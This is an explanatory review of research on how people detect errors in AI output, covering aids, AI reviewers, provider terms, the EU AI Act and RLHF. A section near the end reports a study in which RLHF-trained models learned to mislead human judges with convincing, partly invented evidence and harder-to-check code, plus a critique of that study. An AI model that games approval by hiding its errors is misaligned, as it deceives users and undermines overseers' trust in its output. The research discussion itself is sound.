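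AI doesn't always reduce workload. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people trying to understand existing code had a higher workload with AI, whatever their experience. They had to follow the code and also compare the AI's explanation with their own understanding. People who knew Java better read more efficiently without AI, but using it took them just as much extra effort as it took others. An assistant that writes code saves the user some typing, which may be why Fan and colleagues found a lower workload with AI.

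### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

In 2025 Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their critical thinking when using generative AI. As Zhi and colleagues summarise the results, workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

The pathology experiment found a similar pattern in people's behavior. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, and those who were more confident while using it relied on it more.

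Self-reported effort doesn't show whether people catch errors, though. People can work hard at checking the wrong thing, like the users who confirmed a web agent's arithmetic and missed an error elsewhere. Someone who overlooked a mistake also has no reason to report that they checked too little. And workers may trust AI most on easy tasks, where less checking is sensible. In the survey, these cases would look the same as carelessness.

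People's confidence in their answers also doesn't reliably show whether the AI misled them. In the first puzzle experiment, people with a chatbot averaged 77% confidence, compared with 65% for people without one, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence wasn't related to whether the AI was right.

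Confidence still predicted somewhat which individual puzzles were answered correctly. In the third experiment, a confidence rating 10 points higher was associated with 22% greater odds of a right answer.

### What happens when errors are rare

Errors are common in most of these experiments. The chatbot was wrong on about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment on tools for checking AI answers, 30% of the answers were wrong. A person who uses a good assistant for routine work may encounter serious mistakes much less often.

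People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

One explanation is that people give up sooner on each picture when they rarely find anything. They may also become more reluctant to report a target. Reviewers of AI output would have a good reason for that reluctance. If someone reviewed 1,000 ratings at the same rates as the teaching-video experts (44% of errors caught, 10% false alarms), the results would depend heavily on how many were wrong:

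| Share of ratings that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 220 | 50 | 81% |
| 1% | 4 | 99 | 4% |

A reviewer whose objections are wrong 24 times out of 25 will probably start objecting less. If the reviewer's false alarm rate falls from 10% to 2% while their ability to tell errors from correct work stays the same (a d' of 1.1), their detection rate falls from 44% to about 18%.

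When errors are rare, people can miss a larger share of them and still let fewer through. In 1,000 of Wolfe and colleagues' pictures, people would miss 35 of 500 tools if half of the pictures contained one, and three of 10 if one in a hundred did.

It is uncertain how far the prevalence effect carries over from pictures to AI-written text. None of the AI experiments described here compared groups that received the same errors at different frequencies. Shaw and Nave came closest, because chance decided how many wrong answers each person's chatbot gave. People's overall confidence didn't fall significantly as that number rose, which suggests they had little sense of how often the chatbot was wrong. Programmers seemed less alert once a correct function had followed a visible failure, but that result is based on six people.

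A direct test would need many participants. If one output in a hundred were wrong and each person reviewed 40 outputs, about two thirds of them would never see an error.

### Do people do better at work than in experiments?

Detection rates are probably higher in the laboratory than in everyday work. Participants see more errors than workers do, are often warned about them or told to look for them, and usually have nothing else to do. An office worker may be checking an AI summary between two meetings, after months in which the summaries looked fine.

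On the other hand, professionals know their patients, clients and data, and they can ask a colleague. They also have more at stake than participants working for a $0.20 bonus. The puzzle experiment suggests that motivation can help, although its participants received feedback as well as money. But the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* also had a lot at stake, and they still cited invented cases in a court filing.

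Whether people catch fewer errors at work than in the laboratory probably depends on the error. A doctor can notice someone else's transplant in a patient's notes without looking for mistakes, so the rarity of such errors should matter little, and knowing the patient gives the doctor an advantage over someone in an experiment. But to find a missing symptom or a guessed ticket price, people have to decide to check, and a long run of good output gives them less reason to. Detection rates for errors like these are probably lower at work than in the laboratory.

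## Aids meant to help users catch errors

Designers can give people a reason to check, with a warning or a coloured mark, or make checking quicker, with an explanation or a link. Either kind of aid may just make people more or less suspicious of everything, so researchers have to test it on right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Explanations and source links

Readers should be able to spot faulty reasoning in an explanation and use a link to check the answer against its source. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both aids on 308 US adults. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI system called Theta suggested an answer each time, and half of its answers were wrong.

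| What came with Theta's answer | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Rough d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Three links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and three links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

A negative d' means people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the differences between the rows matter more than the d' values themselves.

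Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, including wrong ones. Acceptance rose by 11 percentage points for right answers but only 4.6 points for wrong ones, and the smaller rise could be chance. So the explanations were useful when Theta was right but didn't help people catch its errors. Programmers also got no better at judging assertions when plain-English comments were added.

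Links did more to help people tell wrong answers from right ones. People who got links rejected wrong answers more often, by 10 percentage points, and right answers less often, by 6 points. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the gain on wrong answers.

Of the 308 participants, though, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked submitted the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may reflect differences between people who choose to click and people who don't. Even those who opened a source usually submitted the wrong answer in these cases, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

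People also took longer on questions when they clicked a link, averaging 2.1 minutes rather than 1.1. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation, and the same is probably true of links. Participants were paid a flat $3.75 for the session, so they had little reason to spend the extra minute.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil stated that the country has more than two thirds of the continent's people, but gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, a share of roughly half. People accepted these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. With only three such questions, other differences between the questions could explain the gap. Still, people usually accepted these answers even though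 the evidence against them was in the same paragraph.

A display can also speed up checking without improving it. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, some with the supporting facts highlighted. The highlights made checking faster but tended to make the students believe an answer was accurate. Users of web agents had a similar experience with a display that linked each requirement to a screenshot.

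### A general notice or a mark on the doubtful words

A general notice appears under every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to doubt. Marking the particular words the AI system is unsure about can help, if its uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared two such aids. Its 400 participants each answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was right about half the time. For one group, it ended with a notice that began "Remember to verify this information". Another group saw words in red or pink that the model had assigned a low probability.

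| Advice | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Rough d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| With a general notice | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| With doubtful words marked | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |

These figures cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Most first answers were wrong, so someone who rejected wrong advice didn't necessarily know the right answer.

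The marks mainly made people more suspicious. They rejected more of the advice, both right and wrong, and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. One likely reason is that a language model can be unsure of a word even when the choice is harmless, such as between "about" and "roughly".

Surprisingly, the bland notice appears to have worked better. But the improvement on the logic questions comes from one of a dozen similar comparisons in the paper and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). There was no clear improvement when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, and the groups' final accuracy didn't differ significantly in either task. Blanchard and colleagues cite the study as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That conclusion fits the bean task better than the logic questions, where the notice seems to have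 changed behaviour.

The session also took most people about ten minutes, while someone who has seen the same warning under every answer for a year has probably stopped reading it. Even fresh warnings have limits, since the business staff who reviewed AI analyses got one every time and still missed serious flaws.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the SUV study, includes a second experiment in which marks helped far more. In that experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool to compare three pairs of cars, and the tool tended to get the last pair wrong. Two groups saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and one of these groups also saw the other measurements in green.

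| Display | Chose the right car in the last pair |
|---|---|
| No colours | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Accuracy on the two routine pairs was about the same in all three groups, and people's searches may explain why. Among people who typed the whole comparison into their first search, those with colours asked a useful follow-up question in 5 of 24 cases on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the faulty one. Those without colours did so in 2 of 19 cases on each pair. This suggests that the colours helped people judge when to check. The colours didn't significantly change how reliable people thought the tool was, so this is one of the few aids that raised detection without lowering trust.

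However, the experiment was set up to favour the marks. Spatharioti and colleagues fed the tool the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the last pair, so red fell mostly on wrong figures and green mostly on right ones. In ordinary use, a model may give a high probability to a wrong figure, and the green mark could discourage users from checking it.

### Making people think first

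Some aids, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, force people to think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff work through a checklist or pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the classic test of such aids before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

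| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Enforced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (implied by the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Enforced thinking more than tripled people's success rate on the meals the AI got wrong, but they still succeeded far less often than people who had never seen a suggestion. None of the three methods was clearly better than the others.

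Overall accuracy rose by only about one point, because people gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but seem to have lost about 5 on the rest. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and the effects had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen by nearly four points. The same delay can therefore improve accuracy with an assistant that is often wrong and reduce it with one that is usually right. However, the 5-point loss is only an estimate from rounded averages, and the real loss could be zero.

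Buçinca and colleagues also found that some people benefited more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

The logic and jar experiment is a newer test with a language model. All participants answered before seeing any advice, yet those given plain advice still rejected only 44% of the wrong advice. A fourth group also had to work out what the AI was recommending. For the logic questions, they saw an argument without its conclusion, and for the jars, the steps of the estimate without the final multiplication.

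On the logic questions, this group rejected 63% of the wrong advice and 42% of the right advice, which gives a d' (a measure of how well they told wrong advice from right) of about 0.5. On the jars, they became less willing to move towards the AI's figure, whether it was good or bad. The share who moved fell from 85% to 57% when the advice was bad and from 91% to 67% when it was good, so d' stayed at about 0.3. Some of them presumably never did the multiplication.

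Researchers have mostly tested these aids in single sessions (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*), so nobody knows whether people keep thinking first once the novelty wears off. A 30-second wait is tolerable for 12 meals in an experiment, but it adds up to 25 minutes a day for an office worker who asks an assistant 50 questions, and the worker may well read email during the waits instead of thinking about the questions.

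### Practice on code with planted bugs

Training might work better than an aid that gets in the way every time. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) built practice with errors into a beginners' programming course at the University of Auckland. Their data cover 917 students and 2,636 sessions, each consisting of one student's work on one task.

Students described a small program to an AI assistant, which wrote the code. If the code failed the hidden tests, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug, such as a loop that starts one position too late or a counter that counts each negative number twice.

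When the first code in a session had a planted bug, 68% of students responded by editing it, and 31% sent a new prompt. Of those who edited, 92% got the program working before they asked the AI again, and the typical fix changed four characters. When the AI had made the error itself, 63% of the students who edited succeeded, and the typical edit changed 24 characters. This comparison is weak evidence of how hard the two kinds of bug are to find, because the system planted bugs only in code that was otherwise correct.

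The 92% measures repair much more than noticing. The course had warned students that the assistant was likely to make mistakes. The system used only planted bugs that failed a test, and the platform showed students a failed test, so no student had to suspect a program that seemed to work. The programmers who worked with silent defects had no such signal and resolved 39%. Their tasks were different, so the two figures can't show how much a failed test helps.

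The assistant also gave students working code in only about 7% of its responses. That is good for practising repairs, but it is unlike most office work, where errors are rare and nothing points to them.

Students in the study by Pădurean and colleagues reported a more careful attitude to AI-written code in a questionnaire afterwards. The study had no comparison group and did not later test whether students noticed more errors, so it is unclear whether that attitude changed what they caught. The study of silent defects is a little more encouraging, since programmers resolved more defects after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. A proper study would give students code that passes its tests but contains a silent defect, and compare their results with those of classmates who had practised only on correct code.

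### A second AI as reviewer

A user can also ask an AI system to review the output. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this works better in a new session, where the AI sees the finished text but not the conversation that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each received five planted errors, each of a different kind. The same model then looked for the errors.

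| Planted error | Found in a new session | Found in the original session |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 50% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 35% |
| Something important missing | 19% | 20% |
| Wording that readers could misunderstand | 19% | 18% |
| Something that wouldn't work in its intended setting | 13% | 18% |

The first version of the paper reported that a review in a new session worked better than an ordinary self-review. Song later withdrew that conclusion after finding that one batch of results couldn't be verified. A review in a new session did clearly work better than a second review in the original session.

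The percentages are uncertain. A program decided whether a finding matched a planted error, partly by comparing keywords, and it may have missed some matches because the new sessions wrote in English and the answer key was in Korean. The number of false alarms is also uncertain. A new session reported an average of 4.5 problems per document, and 3.1 of them matched no planted error, but some of these may have been correct findings that the program failed to match or real faults that nobody had planted.

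Song didn't test human reviewers, so the study can't show whether the AI catches errors that people miss. Other results suggest that this depends on the error. One planted error credited OpenAI with a technical standard that Anthropic had created. A model may have learned who created the standard during training, while most people would have to look it up. Hardly anyone in the pilot for the shopping study found the factual error. A second AI could be most useful for checking widely known facts, such as who created a standard.

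AI review is less promising for omissions, which AI reviewers and clinicians both often missed. It can also miss problems that depend on the user's circumstances, because a reviewer that sees only the finished plan can't know, for example, that a lock has to be on the door within a week. Even with the original request, Song's reviewers found only 9% of the errors that depended on the setting.

An AI reviewer of Song's own paper missed the kinds of errors that people miss. One AI session reviewed a draft and reported 15 errors, including figures in the abstract that didn't match the tables, but it missed invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references. Another session, which focused on the references, found them. But the first published version still attributed figures to another paper that doesn't contain them, and Song corrected this only after checking every citation against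 its source.

The more two reviewers find the same errors, the less the second one adds. Suppose a person finds 40% of the factual errors in a document and an AI reviewer finds 48%. If they miss errors independently, together they find 69%, because the chance that both miss a given error is 0.60 × 0.52, or 31%. If the AI finds everything the person would have found, the total stays at 48%. The students who inspected spreadsheets in groups fell between these two cases.

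The person also has to recognise which of the AI's findings are right. The closest evidence comes from the clinicians who confirmed omissions on a software-generated list. Nobody had planted false findings in the list to test whether the clinicians would reject them, so they may have confirmed some of the software's errors.

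## What follows when the user is the last check

An office worker who reads an AI-written summary and forwards it to a client is often the last check, the final review before someone uses the output. Three numbers determine how many errors reach the client:

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × miss rate

The miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate. In an invented example, a company replaces its AI system with a better one:

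| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Outputs with an error | 100 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 50% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 50 | 6 |
| Errors that get through | 50 | 14 |

Users catch a smaller share of the new system's errors, perhaps because people look less carefully for things that rarely appear, or because the remaining errors are harder to spot. The client is still much better off, because only 20 errors would get through even if users stopped checking.

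The company could lose this benefit by using the new system more. With 5,000 outputs instead of 1,000, 70 errors would get through. The formula also counts every error equally, but 14 errors in contracts could easily do more harm than 50 in meeting notes.

Checking also catches far fewer errors per hour. At two minutes per output, 1,000 outputs take about 33 hours to check. That is 40 minutes for each error caught with the old system and more than five and a half hours with the new one. Skimming most of a good assistant's work may be a sensible use of time, as long as the user carefully checks the few outputs where a mistake would be serious.

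### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose the company adds a second reviewer, who also misses 70% of the errors. It is tempting to multiply 0.70 by 0.70 and conclude that the two together miss 49%, or about 10 of the 20 errors. But that works only if the second reviewer is as good at finding the errors the first one missed as at finding the rest. The general formula is:

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

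If both miss exactly the same errors, the result is 0.70 × 1, and all 14 still get through.

Reviewers can miss the same errors without influencing each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 40% of them, while the other 10 are so hard that both reviewers always miss them. Each reviewer then misses 14 of the 20. All 10 hard errors and 16% of the easy ones get past both reviewers, about 12 in total. A third reviewer of the same kind would catch only about one more, and adding further reviewers would never bring the total below 10.

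Real errors can vary almost this much, as the silent defects in the programming study did. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information the first one lacked. If the first reviewer missed a wrong deposit in the summary of a lease, a colleague who reads only the summary will probably miss it too, but could find it by reading the lease.

AI reviewers have a similar weakness. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash compare two attempts by a smaller model to repair an answer with a planted error. Only one attempt had fixed it. Gemini picked the right one 88% of the time when it could repair the error without help, and 72% when it could do so only after being told how. An AI system that reviews its own work may therefore be weakest on the errors it couldn't avoid.

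### What the providers' terms require

AI companies' contracts generally make users responsible for checking output. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* require people to evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make business customers "solely responsible" for that evaluation. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on outputs, or on actions the AI takes for them, "without independently confirming their accuracy".

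These clauses are typical. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of six AI services as they stood in November 2025. None promised accurate output, even to paying customers. Pandit and colleagues object that the terms give users responsibilities they can't fulfil, because users have no information about how the model works and no control over it.

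The terms also affect who pays for a mistake. Where the law allows, Anthropic limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. OpenAI's European terms are somewhat more generous and make the company responsible for some foreseeable losses.

A company can reasonably refuse to guarantee every answer, since it can't know how each person will use it. But terms of use don't make errors easier to see or quicker to check. A patient who receives a faulty reply from a doctor never agreed to those terms and may have no way to check the reply.

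Courts can also punish people who don't check, as they did with the lawyers who cited invented cases. This gives lawyers a strong reason to look up citations, but it helps less with errors they wouldn't recognise even when they looked.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than these contracts because it also places duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. Two of its articles deal directly with human checking, but only for systems it classes as high-risk.

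Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to spot unexpected performance, override or reverse an output, and stay aware of automation bias, a term the law uses.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A hospital or bank covered by this rule couldn't just tell a busy employee to approve whatever the system produces.

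Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts or toys (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

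Most everyday uses will remain outside both articles, because planning a trip, summarising a meeting, writing a billing program and analysing a shop's returns are not normally high-risk. The Act's definition of a deployer, as quoted by the German technology association VDE, also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. It is less clear whether AI-drafted replies to patients are high-risk, because that may depend on whether the software counts as a medical device.

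A general chatbot can raise a similar problem. OpenAI's European consumer terms prohibit using output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to hire them or give them credit. DLA Piper (2026) warns that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such an exclusion may not keep a product out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class if the provider also markets it for recruitment. Having a person review the output doesn't change the classification, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for some systems that don't materially influence a decision.

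One duty already covers ordinary office use. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the 2026 regulation softened this duty, they had to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate. A short course on chatbots might meet the current requirement, but the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when a chatbot's advice contained errors.

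The requirement to make overseers aware of automation bias has a similar limitation. The shoppers and travellers who answered clarifying questions knew they should double-check the plans, but still read them faster. An overseer who knows about the bias may also have too many cases to check each one carefully. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

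Article 14 requires more than awareness for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate checks stop one reviewer from copying the other, but they help less if both see the same resemblance in the same blurred photograph.

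### When developers learn from approval

Errors that users miss can also affect later versions of the AI. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and the model learns to produce answers that would receive high ratings. Ordinary users' ratings can also contribute. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, the company may train on a conversation a user has rated, even if the user has opted out of training.

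Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users approve every answer in which they don't notice an error. If they miss half of the errors, they approve 950 answers. The approval rate gives the developer no reason to fix the 50 errors that users missed, because users already approved those answers. The model could gain the same approval for the other 50 answers by correcting the errors or by making them harder to notice.

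*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make errors harder to notice, using small models that are now long out of date. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a two-choice question about a long passage. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions to compare the model before and after training.

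The reading model was trained with two reward models, programs that score answers in place of a person. One imitated people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other imitated judgements on this task. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Miss rate, before → after |
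|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. In the task-specific reading test, people's verdicts became less accurate than random guessing.

The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The trained model's programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct, and those models misled people far less often.

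### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found serious problems in the training. In the reading task, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model received only the first 482 during training, so it usually couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

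When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a model that could read longer texts, and had it reason step by step. This time accuracy rose along with the reward.

The missing text doesn't explain everything, though. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply but no longer fell as the reward rose. They corrected only one of the three setups, the one with general preferences, and didn't repeat the tests with people.

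The original researchers replied that developers often cut long texts in training. They had kept the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long sources either. That describes many users fairly, but it is a weaker reason for hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer the question. The researchers had mentioned neither choice in their paper.

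The experiment therefore shows that people can get worse at judging a model trained this way. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, or that any effect would be as large. Testing the corrected model on people would help settle this.

Chandna and colleagues still accept the general concern. They say production systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than ratings from paid annotators. The concern is therefore particularly relevant to everyday users, who may rate an answer without checking it.

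### What users can add

Users know things that even a better model couldn't infer, such as whether they live in Washington state or need a lock on the door by Friday.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a large and a small model to improve faulty answers, with and without feedback. Their results support the idea that AI systems correct more of their mistakes when they receive feedback.

| Source of the feedback | Cases | Large model fixed the problem, without → with feedback | Small model fixed the problem, without → with feedback |
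|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an AI, about errors that it had planted | 2,000 | 86% → 96% | 43% → 78% |
| Written by real users in conversations with chatbots | 1,000 | 70% → 89% | 26% → 53% |

So only the smaller set of feedback came from real users. Its results are also less reliable, because an AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed. The judge's agreement with a human check was 0.81 for the artificial cases but only 0.24 for the real ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test also favoured the models that saw the feedback, because the judge checked whether an answer addressed that same feedback.

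These users had already noticed something to complain about, so the study can't measure how many problems other users missed. The researchers also tried to remove feedback that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Removing it makes sense for training a model that serves everyone, but it leaves out much of what users know best.

In a smaller test on artificial cases, telling the large model only that its answer was wrong raised its success rate from 86% to 90%. So users who suspect a problem may be able to help even if they can't name it. An assistant could offer a "something seems off" button for this, provided it then looked for evidence and didn't just defend its answer.

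### Other ways to stop errors

An organisation can use software to stop some errors before anyone sees the output. The software can add a hotel's mandatory fee to the room price and compare the total with the user's budget, or look up every citation in a legal database. These checks suit rules a computer can apply exactly, but they can't enforce a deadline the user never mentioned. A person may also still have to sort through false alarms, as the researchers did for *GhostCite*.

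Sampling audits can find errors that users have missed. A specialist compares a random selection of approved outputs with their sources, with enough time to do it properly. In the invented company with the new AI system, 14 of the 994 outputs that users approved are wrong. An audit of 100 would have nearly a one in four chance of finding none of them, so the company would need to check several hundred to estimate the miss rate with much confidence. Article 26 could make such audits easier for high-risk systems because it requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

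An audit can show the company where to focus its effort, though it doesn't correct the outputs it doesn't check. If most of the missed errors are guessed prices, for instance, the company can make the AI show every estimate separately.

Making actions reversible gives people more time to notice a mistake, even after they approve an action. An agent can put a pizza order in the cart without paying for it, and an assistant can book a hotel room that the user can cancel for free. But this works only if someone notices the error while it can still be undone. A missing dish may be obvious when the user opens the cart, while a symptom missing from a medical note may not be noticed until much later, if ever.

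People can also spend their checking time on the outputs where errors would cost most. Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 outputs are important, and two of those contain an error that would cost $10,000. The other 900 contain 18 errors that would cost $50 each. Checking everything for two minutes takes as long as checking only the important outputs for 20 minutes each. If the short check catches 30% of errors and the long one 80%, the expected results are:

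| How the company spends the 33 hours | Errors caught | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on every output | 6.0 | $6,270 |
| Twenty minutes on each important output | 1.6 | $16,000 |

The longer checks catch fewer errors but prevent far more of the loss. They would still prevent slightly more of it if they caught only 32% of the errors in the important outputs, so the conclusion doesn't depend on people becoming much better at checking.

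Reviewing only some outputs closely depends on knowing which ones are important before anyone has found an error. An AI-drafted reply that attributes a child's symptoms to a stomach virus looks routine, even when the child has diabetic ketoacidosis. A clinic that chose messages for closer review by reading the drafts could overlook that one. It would do better to choose them by the symptoms the parent described, before the doctor saw the AI's answer.
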